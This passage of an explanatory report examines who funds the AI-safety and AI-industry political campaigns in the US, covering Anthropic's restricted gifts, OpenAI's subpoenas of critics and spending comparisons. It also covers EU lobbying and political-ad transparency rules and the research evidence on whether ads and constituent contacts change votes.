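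Most of the named donors work in AI. Six Anthropic employees, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Public First super PAC $3.15 million, nearly two-thirds of what it raised. Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave smaller sums. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this arrangement in the spring, when the nonprofit had given its super PACs at least $5.5 million. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with secret donors, Build American AI, but its super PACs name the people and companies that fund them. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Cohen told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard", which is true of Washington generally, but it is awkward for a group whose website lists "Accountability and Transparency"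 as its top AI policy issue. The secrecy keeps voters from knowing who paid for an ad, though the group could reply that it doesn't hurt people in the way that secrecy about a dangerous model can.

### Anthropic's gifts and the election ban

Anthropic is the only publicly known donor to Public First Action. It has given twice, and Amodei gave separately to the super PAC.

| Donor and recipient | Date | Amount | Condition |
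|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to Public First Action | Announced 12 February 2026 | $20 million | Not for influencing elections (disclosed in April) |
| Dario Amodei to the Public First super PAC | 4 May 2026 | $1 million | None reported |
| Anthropic to Public First Action | Announced 21 July 2026 | $20 million | Not for influencing any federal, state or local candidate's election |

When Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift, it said the money would support public education and AI safeguards, and complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. It did not mention a ban on election spending, and reporters understandably took the gift as campaign money, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

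The restriction became public two months later, after Transformer asked Anthropic whether its donation was legal. Federal contractors may not give money to influence federal elections. A spokesperson said the company had barred the money from being used in federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. In July, Anthropic (2026) said the ban also covered candidates for state and local office and applied to both gifts.

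Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier reports. Transformer wrote that the confusion had probably helped the group, because candidates and other donors believed a very rich company was ready to spend on elections. Some of the money that made Public First look formidable could not be spent on elections.

Amodei's $1 million is different because an executive of a contractor can give his own money, and the super PAC could use it for or against candidates, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) noted. The public learned of the gift in mid-July, three weeks after the New York primary on which the network spent the most. The gift raises the same doubt as OpenAI president Greg Brockman's personal gifts to Leading the Future.

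### What the ban can and cannot ensure

If Public First Action keeps Anthropic's $40 million in a separate account and spends it only on research, polling and issue ads, Anthropic has not paid for an election ad. The separation matters legally, and it lets the company say truthfully that it did not fund the campaign for Bores.

The ban does much less to limit the network's election spending. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million from various donors and plans to spend $15 million on education and $15 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can use the company's money for all its educational work and move the $15 million it had planned for education to elections, which doubles its election budget without breaking the company's condition.

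Tax law could make the effect larger. Lawyers have usually interpreted the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work as less than half of the group's spending. Public First Action had sent its super PACs $24.3 million by the end of September, so it would need to spend more than that on other things to stay under half. Anthropic's two gifts together would cover this, though the first alone would not. So a dollar that Anthropic restricts to education can allow the group to spend almost another dollar from other donors on elections.

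This doesn't prove that Public First Action moved money around in response to the gifts. Its other donors may have wanted to pay for elections from the beginning, and the group might have raised enough for education without Anthropic. Outsiders can't check, because the group's tax return will show its total political spending without matching each expense to a donor.

The line between educating the public and campaigning in elections is also unclear. Public First Action ran an ad saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. TelecomLive attributed the ad campaign in his district to a super PAC, but Transformer attributes this ad to the nonprofit. The ad doesn't tell anyone how to vote, so it may not count as political activity under the tax rules, though Gottheimer would probably have welcomed it a month before an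 election.

By the tests in the first section, Public First has some independence from Anthropic. Carson led Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which held similar views, before the company gave Public First Action anything. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given $20 million. If that is right, Anthropic supplied at most a quarter of the money then and about 40% after its second gift. The network could survive without the company. More than half of its money comes from donors it has not named, so it is unclear whether it depends on another donor.

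### Guardrails Alliance

A second group, Guardrails Alliance, began in June 2026 with money from technology workers, unions and parents. Two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, founded it. It had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million, according to Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026). Less than two weeks later, its super PAC reported nearly $400,000 in cash. The rest of the $5 million may have been pledges, money already spent, or money in its affiliated 501(c)(4), which doesn't have to report its balance to the FEC.

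Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that the super PAC and the nonprofit had together raised $11.7 million by mid-October. Published accounts do not give separate totals for the two, so it is unclear how much came from donors the public can identify.

Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million on its first general-election ads, which ran on YouTube, streaming television and other digital outlets. The ads opposed Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Leading the Future had supported all three. Some Democrats complained that opposing members of their own party could help elect Republicans who would regulate AI less. That concern hardly applied in Gomez's district, where his opponent was a democratic socialist.

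*Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that the related group Guardrails Action also wrote to candidates, warning that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. Leading the Future's critics object to this sort of threat. Guardrails has far less money to carry it out, but a candidate who receives the letter is asked to choose a position on AI law under pressure from a super PAC's allies, as Bores was.

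### The nonprofits behind the state bills

Much of the advocacy for state AI laws came from nonprofits that were campaigning before these super PACs existed. The funding of some is easier to trace than that of others.

**Encode** began as a youth organisation in 2020. It co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, where co-sponsoring a bill means helping to develop it and lobbying for it. Encode says Elon Musk does not fund it.

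**The Future of Life Institute** supported SB 1047. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. The institute has disclosed both gifts. Buterin's gift was large enough that the institute doesn't need to please later donors.

**Americans for Responsible Innovation** collected signatures against preemption and bought the ads in Lori Trahan's district. As a 501(c)(4), it does not have to name its donors.

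**The Tech Oversight Project** helped organise the parents' letter for New York's RAISE Act, and its parent organisation receives money from the Omidyar Network and other philanthropies. The project's *Election 2026* (2026) tracks 17 AI-related political committees and their donors. The page's note on methods says that the project isn't affiliated with any of them, but doesn't say who funds the project.

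Readers can sometimes identify a nonprofit's funders from the funders' own records. Private foundations must list their grants in their public tax returns, and some publish them sooner on their websites, so a foundation's grant is disclosed even if the recipient keeps its donors secret. This method doesn't identify individuals who give directly or through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity, which makes the grant in its own name.

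Curi reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded AI safety groups for years. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to executives at AI companies, especially Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor.

### The charge that a competitor is paying

Opponents often call these groups "doomers", meaning people who exaggerate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. They also say that a small circle of rich donors makes the movement look larger than it is. Crozier (2026) argues in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that organisations warning about AI present themselves as independent while taking money from Anthropic's allies. In October 2025, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get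 rules that would favour it, which economists call regulatory capture.

The claim that rich donors fund these groups is largely correct. A few philanthropists and well-paid AI researchers supply much of the known money. But Leading the Future, on the other side, also raised nearly all its money from four people, so the number of donors is a poor reason to trust one side over the other.

Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began donating after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He had watched crypto money shape candidates' positions in 2024 and did not want that to happen again. Cohen gave a similar reason. Leading the Future thus seems to have helped its opponents raise money, and it may also have helped Bores become well known.

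The Future of Life Institute is seven years older than Anthropic and Encode is a year older, which doesn't fit the idea that Anthropic created the movement. In 2023 the institute also called for all AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months, which would have stopped Anthropic along with its rivals. A front group for Anthropic would be very unlikely to ask for that. The company and these nonprofits more plausibly grew out of overlapping circles of people who were already worried about AI, some of whom later became rich. If so, the groups are less separate than their names suggest.

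It is harder to tell whether Anthropic seeks rules that favour it. In February it wrote that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Limiting the rules this way addresses the usual complaint that large companies support expensive rules to keep small ones out. In July Anthropic went further and said governments should have a way to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, which could stop its own releases.

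A rule that burdens every large developer can still help one of them. Anthropic already tests its models and publishes how it manages risks, so a law requiring both would probably cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Anthropic also asks for tighter controls on chip exports and action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a model on another company's outputs. Those policies may well be good for national security, but they would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The company's interest in its proposals is a good reason to read them closely before accepting or rejecting them.

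### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit against it to ask some of its critics who was funding them. Musk had sued over the company's plan to move away from nonprofit control, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his request to block that plan. In August OpenAI subpoenaed documents from Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin.

Calvin described the subpoenas publicly in October. A sheriff's deputy had served him with one at home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI had asked Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk. While the Legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI had also asked Calvin for his private messages about the bill with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas. One was the Midas Project, a small watchdog. Its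 founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists and congressional offices he had talked to about the company's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that subpoenas to outside parties were a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode had joined the dispute on Musk's side soon after he sued, and OpenAI wanted to know whether he was backing the group. Calvin replied that Musk had nothing to do with Encode, and that OpenAI was using an unrelated case to intimidate people who supported a bill it would have to obey. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

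OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether Musk was funding nonprofits that criticized it. He was a competitor and its opponent in court, and he had funded the Future of Life Institute a decade earlier. If he had secretly paid several nonprofits to attack OpenAI's restructuring, that would have been the kind of hidden campaign this report covers. OpenAI's demand for messages about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because a legislator's emails about a safety bill would reveal little about who should control OpenAI.

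Calvin said he did not hand over the documents, and OpenAI produced no public evidence that Musk was funding Encode. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed before Calvin told his story, but they could still have taken up a good deal of the recipients' lawyers' time. They also show that access to donor information can be unequal. A company with a lawsuit and enough lawyers can demand the names of a group's donors, while a voter or legislator has to wait for the group's tax return, which doesn't name them.

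### Comparing the two sides' money

Published totals for the two sides often mix pledges with money received, or compare one network with a whole movement. In early 2026 Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported that the group's own filings for 2025 showed $50.1 million. Planned gifts can also fall through. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million in September, partly because OpenAI's staff objected.

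Each row of the table compares the two main networks on the same kind of money at the same date. The table leaves out transfers within each network.

| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Announced fundraising, including nonprofits, by 21 July 2026 | More than $140 million | More than $100 million |
| Super PAC receipts by 30 September | About $76 million | About $30 million |
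| Share of those receipts from a nonprofit with unnamed donors | None | About 82% |
| Independent expenditures by 1 December | About $37.6 million | About $26.4 million |

Public First's announced figure is the $80 million it had claimed three weeks earlier plus Anthropic's July gift. The final row combines Transformer's totals with Citation Needed's figure for American Mission.

Leading the Future's super PACs raised about two and a half times as much as Public First's but spent only 1.4 times as much on election messages. Public First spent nearly everything it had, more than half of it on the campaign for Bores. Leading the Future kept a large reserve and gave $3 million to its Florida committee, which federal totals for election messages don't include.

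The last row omits some of Public First's spending too. In October it gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress. It had made at least one such gift before, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). The October gift was larger than the network's own general-election advertising, which came to about $1 million by late October, judging by The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) and its separate figure for Leading the Future.

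Hashim and Irwin wrote in mid-October that Leading the Future, whose spending they put at $28.4 million, faced a safety coalition willing to outspend it. Curi had just reported a combined $48 million for AI safety groups and individual donors, citing an analysis without naming who compiled it. The coalition's figure is much larger, but this compares every donor on one side with a single network on the other. Meta alone had a reported $65 million for state races, and the pro-Trump Innovation Council had announced a $100 million campaign. If even half of that money was spent, the industry and its allies spent more than the safety coalition.

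The Campaign Legal Center's total of more than $180 million, cited at the start of this reference, is a reasonable estimate of how much the AI industry has put into politics, but it is misleading as a measure of opposition to regulation. The Center counts Anthropic among the AI companies and investors that gave the money, and describes all of it as an effort to elect sympathetic candidates. Anthropic was asking for more regulation and had barred its donations from being used in elections.

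## The European Union: rules that cover ads about legislation

The European Union passed its main AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act applies in stages, and from 2025 companies campaigned largely over when it would take effect. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, began in August 2025. Most rules for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, were due to start a year later.

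### The campaign to stop the clock

On 3 July 2025 chief executives published an open letter asking the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, for a two-year "clock-stop" on both sets of duties. According to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), they represented 44 companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas and the French AI developer Mistral. They warned that unclear and overlapping rules would make Europe less competitive in AI. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* reports that the recipients included Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president. She had already said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause the law if technical standards and guidelines were not ready.

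The letter appears on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, alongside a report by General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a senior partner at the firm, signs the website's introduction on the initiative's behalf. General Catalyst led a large investment in Mistral in 2024. It is unclear who pays for the initiative. Airbus and BNP Paribas use AI themselves and signed under their own names, so they are hardly fronts for an investor. But a reader might not guess from the initiative's name that an American firm had a large part in it.

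Trade associations also wanted a pause. CCIA Europe, whose members include Meta, Apple and Google, called for one about a week before the letter. It is the Brussels office of the association that Google paid in California. A request from European manufacturers and banks was probably more persuasive in Brussels than the same request from American technology companies.

On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups funded mostly by philanthropic foundations, was among them, according to its *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025). In the letter, published as EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), the signatories argued that the Commission should concentrate on applying and enforcing its existing digital laws. They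 also feared that once the Commission reopened the Act, legislators would weaken the protections as well as postpone them.

The Commission did not accept a general delay at first, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. In November, its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The European Parliament (2026) approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied.

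| Rules | Original start | Start under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children or non-consensual intimate images | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

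The new dates come from SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Leaseurope, a trade federation for leasing companies, gives August 2026 as the old date for both kinds of high-risk system, but the original Act gave systems built into products an extra year.

The companies had asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for products. They got no delay for general-purpose models, so the change helps a developer such as OpenAI less than it helps a bank that uses AI to assess borrowers. Legislators also added bans that the companies had not requested in their letter, and gave developers two months less to introduce watermarks than the Commission had proposed.

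It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to the delay. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains the delay partly by a wish to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the high-risk rules began. This is a good practical reason, because the standards are meant to turn broad legal duties into specific procedures, and a company that guesses wrong may have to redo the work. Virkkunen had raised the possibility of such a delay before the letter appeared. The campaign may still have made a delay easier to propose by showing that large European employers wanted it. The delay hurts people such as job applicants, who must wait another 16 months for protection against badly designed screening systems.

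### What the Transparency Register shows

The EU's main lobbying record is the Transparency Register, a public database that the Commission, the Parliament and the Council (which represents national governments) run together. Their 2021 agreement covers direct and indirect attempts to influence them, including meetings, responses to consultations, communication campaigns, grassroots initiatives, commissioned polls and open letters. Organising the "Stop the Clock" letter was therefore the kind of activity the register covers, even if the organisers never spoke to an official. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act's standard definition would exclude such a letter if the organisers only published it.

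The institutions call the register mandatory, but they enforce it mainly by refusing access. An unregistered lobbyist cannot meet a commissioner, for example. A group that only publishes letters and buys ads loses much less by not registering.

A company's entry lists its yearly spending on EU lobbying, the number of staff involved, the laws and policies it tracks, the associations it belongs to and the consultancies it hires. A trade association's entry also lists its members. Consultancies must name their clients and give a range for what each one paid.

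Registrants estimate their own spending and report it in broad bands, so a company that spent €101,000 and one that spent €199,000 would both report €100,000 to €199,999. As in the American reports, a single figure covers all of a company's lobbying for the period. The register's staff can check entries and remove an organisation that breaks the rules, but they cannot fine it.

The register requires more information about donors from groups like EDRi than from trade associations. An organisation that does not represent commercial interests must give its total budget and name anyone who contributed more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of that budget. A trade association lists its members but does not have to say what each one pays. An association that gets half its income from one company could therefore have much the same entry as one whose members all pay equally.

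### Ads about legislation

The European Union regulates paid political messages under a separate law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages by or for political actors such as parties and candidates, unless the messages are purely private or commercial. It also covers a message from anyone else if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or "a legislative or regulatory process" at European, national, regional or local level.

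To decide whether a message falls in the second category, a publisher considers its content, sponsor, language, timing, audience and purpose. The message must have a clear and substantial link to the vote or law in question. An ad does not become political just because it later influences legislators.

This test is broader than the American ones because it doesn't require a call to action, a mention of a politician or a nearby election. Paid ads like those the AI Alliance ran against New York's RAISE Act would probably have counted as political in the EU.

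Each political ad must carry a label with:

- a statement that it is a political ad;
- the name of its sponsor and of any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor;
- the election or legislative process it concerns;
- a statement if the sponsor or publisher used targeting techniques;
- a link or directions to a longer transparency notice.

The publisher gives the sponsor's contact details in the notice, along with the dates of the ad and the total paid for it and, where relevant, for the whole campaign. The publisher also states whether the money was public or private and whether it came from inside or outside the EU. If someone other than the sponsor or its controller paid for the ad, the publisher must name them too. Publishers must keep these notices for seven years.

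The regulation also limits targeting. Online advertisers may use a person's data to target political ads only if they collected it from that person and got explicit consent to use it for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions.

The European Commission must set up a public repository of online political ads and their notices, searchable by several criteria at once. The largest platforms must supply their ads as soon as they publish them, and other online publishers must do so within 72 hours. The Commission adopted the technical rules in April 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026). As of September 2026, it was still working to set up the repository.

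### Meta and Google stop selling political ads

Two of the largest sellers of online advertising left this market before the rules fully applied. Google announced its decision in November 2024, saying that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale and that important technical guidance might come too late. The concern about timing proved reasonable, since the European Commission published its *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) only two days before the rules applied.

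Meta followed in October 2025. In *Prohibiting social issue, electoral and political ads in the EU*, it blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" and complained that the targeting limits would make ads less relevant to the people who see them.

The companies also had a commercial reason to leave. *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that political parties spent about €9 million on Facebook and Instagram ads for the 2024 European elections. Meta's worldwide revenue that year was more than $160 billion. Fines under the regulation can reach 6% of annual worldwide turnover, which for Meta would be nearly $10 billion. A regulator would be very unlikely to impose the maximum for a few mislabelled ads, but even a small fine could exceed what Meta earned from them.

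The withdrawal covers ads about legislation as well as elections. Google's *European Union (EU) political advertising* repeats the regulation's definition, so it prohibits ads designed to influence a bill anywhere in the EU, which is much broader than Google's definition of an election ad in the United States. Meta's European ban also covers ads about social issues. An association that wants Germans to oppose an AI law can no longer buy a Facebook ad asking them to, and neither can EDRi if it wants to defend the law.

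Campaigners can still use newspapers, news websites, billboards and paid influencers, and broadcasters where national law allows. For a campaign about the AI Act, a sponsored newsletter read by a few thousand officials and lobbyists may be a better buy than Facebook ads. A small charity trying to reach parents nationwide has lost more. Simon, of the rights group Liberties, had warned that the vague definition could cover civil-society advocacy and public discussion. EPD's *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising* raises the same concern about advocacy and fundraising campaigns.

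Researchers also lost information. Bressanelli and Bernardi warn of a significant transparency gap, because some major platforms limited or closed their political ad archives before the public repository was ready. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, still requires the largest platforms to archive all their ads, so a political ad that gets past the ban may appear in those archives. But platforms only have to keep it for a year after it last ran, and they do not have to publish its price. When the new repository opens, it will contain few ads from Meta or Google if both keep to their bans.

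### One ad against an AI bill

Suppose the European Parliament is considering an amendment that would add new tests for high-risk AI systems. An AI company in California gives €200,000 to a 60-member trade association in Brussels. The association pays an agency €30,000 to write an ad and a news website €50,000 to run it for two weeks. The ad reads "Europe's start-ups can't afford Amendment 12".

The website must first ask the association to declare whether the ad is political. The ad clearly is political, because it attacks a specific amendment while legislators are considering it. The table shows what a reader could then learn from the label and the notice.

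| Fact | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| The ad is political and concerns the AI bill | Yes, on the label |
| The association is the sponsor | Yes, on the label |
| The company supplied money | Only if it controls the association, pays for the ad itself, or is the real sponsor |
| The ad cost €80,000 | Yes, in the notice |
| The money came from a private source outside the EU | Yes, in the notice, but without the source's name |
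| The ad runs for two weeks | Yes, in the notice |
| How many people saw it | Yes, where the website can measure this |
| The website used personal data to choose who sees it | Yes, on the label, with details in or alongside the notice |
| The agency wrote it | Not required |

On the day the ad appeared, a reader would learn what it cost and which bill it concerned. None of the American rules for issue ads requires this. The €80,000 would be given as a single figure rather than a range. A journalist could ask the agency and the website for more details, and they would normally have to answer within a month, but they could combine amounts or give ranges to protect their commercial interests.

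Whether the label would name the company is the hardest part to predict. The regulation defines a sponsor as whoever requests the ad or has it made on their behalf. If the company wrote the slogan and told the association to run it, the company is arguably the sponsor. If it gave €200,000 for general lobbying and the association's board chose the ad, the label would name only the association, unless the company controlled it. Control means decisive influence, for example through ownership or the right to determine the board's decisions, and a large gift does not necessarily give a donor that influence. The same rule would let a group like Build American AI keep its donors' names secret unless one of them controlled it.

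The source of the money may also be unclear. Once the gift is in the association's bank account with the fees of 59 other members, the association could say that European members paid for the ad. The website does not have to investigate the declaration, and must ask for a correction only if it is obviously wrong given the ad, the sponsor or the context.

National authorities have to catch the less obvious cases, but not every country was ready to do so. According to Liberties, Hungary's justice ministry confirmed in January 2026 that the country had neither designated an authority nor set penalties. A Hungarian website that left the label off would have broken the law with little risk of a fine.

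### Letters, meetings and influencers

The regulation's labelling rules apply to paid advertising services, so they would not have covered the "Stop the Clock" letter as it appeared on the initiative's own website. If the companies had paid a newspaper to print it, the newspaper would have had to label the letter and disclose the price. An opinion article is also exempt if an editor chooses to publish it and nobody pays for it.

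A private meeting with an official is not an ad either, so it needs no label, even when a chief executive uses it to argue for a delay. The Transparency Register and the institutions' published lists of meetings cover many of these meetings. A list can show that a company met a commissioner's staff about the AI Act, but it usually describes the subject only briefly.

The rules for paid influencers are less settled. The regulation covers someone who is paid to post about a bill, but a platform that receives no money for the post does not have to treat it as an ad. In its comments on the draft repository rules, Liberties argued that neither the platform nor the influencer would have to send the post to the repository. The text is less clear, because it gives every online publisher of political ads 72 hours to submit them, and an influencer might count as a publisher. Bressanelli and Bernardi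 also found it unclear how to classify influencers and which duties apply to them. Campaigners have more reason to pay influencers now that Facebook and Google are closed to political ads.

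## Whether paid campaigns and funding labels change opinions and votes

Disclosure rules are based on the assumptions that paid campaigns can change people's minds and that people react differently once they know who is paying. Researchers have tested both assumptions in experiments, mostly on topics other than AI. Ads usually have small effects, but messages from a legislator's constituents can have large ones.

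A campaign about an AI bill could work in at least three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

| Possible effect | A good test | Why the test is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The public changes its opinion of the bill | Show the ad to a random half of a sample, then ask everyone the same question, ideally again weeks later | People in a survey pay more attention than people scrolling through Facebook |
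| Legislators vote differently or rewrite the bill | Choose at random which legislators the campaign will target, then compare what they do | A bill has only one final text, so a rewrite has no comparison group |
| Legislators stop proposing such bills | Compare legislators who face a threat with similar colleagues who don't | Nobody keeps a list of the bills that legislators decided not to write |

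### Why a weakened bill is poor evidence

Governor Hochul weakened New York's RAISE Act after two groups bought ads against it. The timing is consistent with the ads having worked, but direct lobbying, fundraisers and the example of California's milder law could also explain the change. Researchers can't isolate the effect of the ads because they can't observe what would have happened without them.

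A group with a limited budget will tend to advertise against bills it thinks it can defeat, so those bills may fail more often than others even if the ads do nothing. But if groups spend most heavily against bills that are almost certain to pass, effective ads can look useless.

Analysts have probably given ads too much credit for a political outcome before. In the early 1990s, health insurers ran television ads against President Clinton's health reform, featuring a couple called Harry and Louise. *Issue Advertising and Legislative Voting on the Affordable Care Act* (Reynolds and Hall, 2018) reports that several analysts credited the ads with the reform's failure, but other scholars thought that claim was overstated.

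*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that all 11 candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, opposed in the 2026 midterms lost. This doesn't show that the groups' opposition caused the losses, because the groups didn't pick the candidates at random. One of the 11, Aaron Flint, was a Republican in a close Montana race in a year when Democrats won most of the close races, so he might have lost anyway.

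A campaign's own polls don't show whether its ads changed votes. During the New York primary in which Alex Bores was running, the two AI networks, Public First and Leading the Future, both gave reporters polls as evidence that their ads were working. Public First's poll had Bores in the lead and Leading the Future's did not, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Even an accurate poll would have shown only where the race stood. The New Republic's *Do political ads even work* points out that no candidate will willingly stop advertising to create a control group.

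Documents often show influence on a bill's wording better than statistics do. The amendments to a California social media bill closely matched Meta's recommendations, which suggests that the company influenced the text, but not that any ad helped.

### Small effects on public opinion

The most thorough test of American campaign ads is Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. Over 29 weeks in 2016, they recruited representative samples of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov. Each week they randomly assigned some people to watch one or two new presidential campaign ads and others to watch a car insurance ad. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. In total, they tested 49 ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

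On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the direction its sponsor wanted. That is equivalent to one viewer in 20 changing their rating by one point and the rest not changing theirs. The average effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, but given the margin of error, the true figure could be from slightly below zero to about two points.

Coppock and colleagues found little sign that these averages hid a few very persuasive ads. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents reacted similarly. Ads from outside groups were not clearly more or less persuasive than ads from the candidates' own campaigns. *Errata*, published later, corrects eight errors in the paper, none of which affects its conclusions.

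A survey measures opinions just after people have watched an ad, before they can forget it. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) looked at real votes instead. They randomised where a set of political ads ran, and the ads appeared more than 1.1 million times. The effect on the Democratic vote share in each precinct was again small.

A well-funded group can test ads before paying to run them, and if it runs only the best ones, it should do somewhat better than the average. Hewitt et al. (2024) describe a testing firm, Swayable, whose clients included candidates in 20 of the 36 House races rated as toss-ups in 2022.

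Ads about AI bills might also be more persuasive than ads about presidential candidates. By the autumn of 2016 nearly every voter had an opinion of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, while few New Yorkers in 2025 had one about the RAISE Act. An ad is often the first thing a voter hears about a bill, and may be the only thing. But legislators know that an opinion formed from one 30-second ad is probably easy to reverse.

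The New York ads probably did not change public opinion much, even on a generous estimate. The American Innovators Network's ads appeared about 8 million times on Google and Facebook. If 2 million New Yorkers saw them four times each, and one viewer in 100 turned against the bill as a result, that would be 20,000 people in a state of nearly 20 million. One poll had found 84% support for the bill.

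### Issue ads and votes in Congress

Groups that buy issue ads often aim them at a small audience. *Targeted Issue Advertising and Legislative Strategy* (Hall and Reynolds, 2012), a study of a fight over Medicare, treats issue ads as part of a strategy for influencing particular legislators. The ads about preemption in Lori Trahan's and Josh Gottheimer's districts fit that description.

Reynolds and Hall later tested whether such ads work. In 2009 interest groups spent more than $200 million on television ads about the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform. The researchers used television station records to estimate how much advertising each congressional district received, then compared this with how House members voted in committee and on the floor. They found "negligible evidence" that the ads had changed any votes.

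The researchers did not randomise the ads, so targeting could have distorted the result. They expected targeting to exaggerate the ads' effect, but they found no effect, even among the members most likely to change their votes.

This result is discouraging for anyone planning to spend $10 million on ads about preemption, but it may not apply to AI bills. The health reform was the most closely watched bill in years, and party leaders and groups on both sides put heavy pressure on members. A vote on an AI bill that divides both parties might be easier to change. The study also measured votes rather than changes to a bill's text, which account for much of the industry's success with AI bills.

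### Calls and emails from constituents

The evidence for grassroots lobbying is stronger. Daniel Bergan, a political scientist at Michigan State University, worked with advocacy coalitions that were already asking people to contact their legislators. MSUToday (2023) reports that he studied such campaigns in New Hampshire and Michigan. He randomly chose which legislators would receive the messages, so he could compare legislators who were similar in other respects.

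Bergan studied emails supporting a bill on smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire and concluded that "the effect of e-mail campaigns on legislators is substantial". Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009) reprints the passage.

Bergan and Richard Cole then ran an experiment in which constituents phoned Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised a legislator's probability of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points, according to the working paper's abstract, as quoted in Washington Monthly. In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) adds that the effect did not depend on the legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was.

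A twelve-point effect would decide many close votes. But Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so even a well-designed experiment there gives an imprecise estimate. An anti-bullying bill also has few determined opponents, so a legislator who hears from three parents may hear nothing from the other side. On an AI bill, she will probably have heard from both Google and Common Sense Media.

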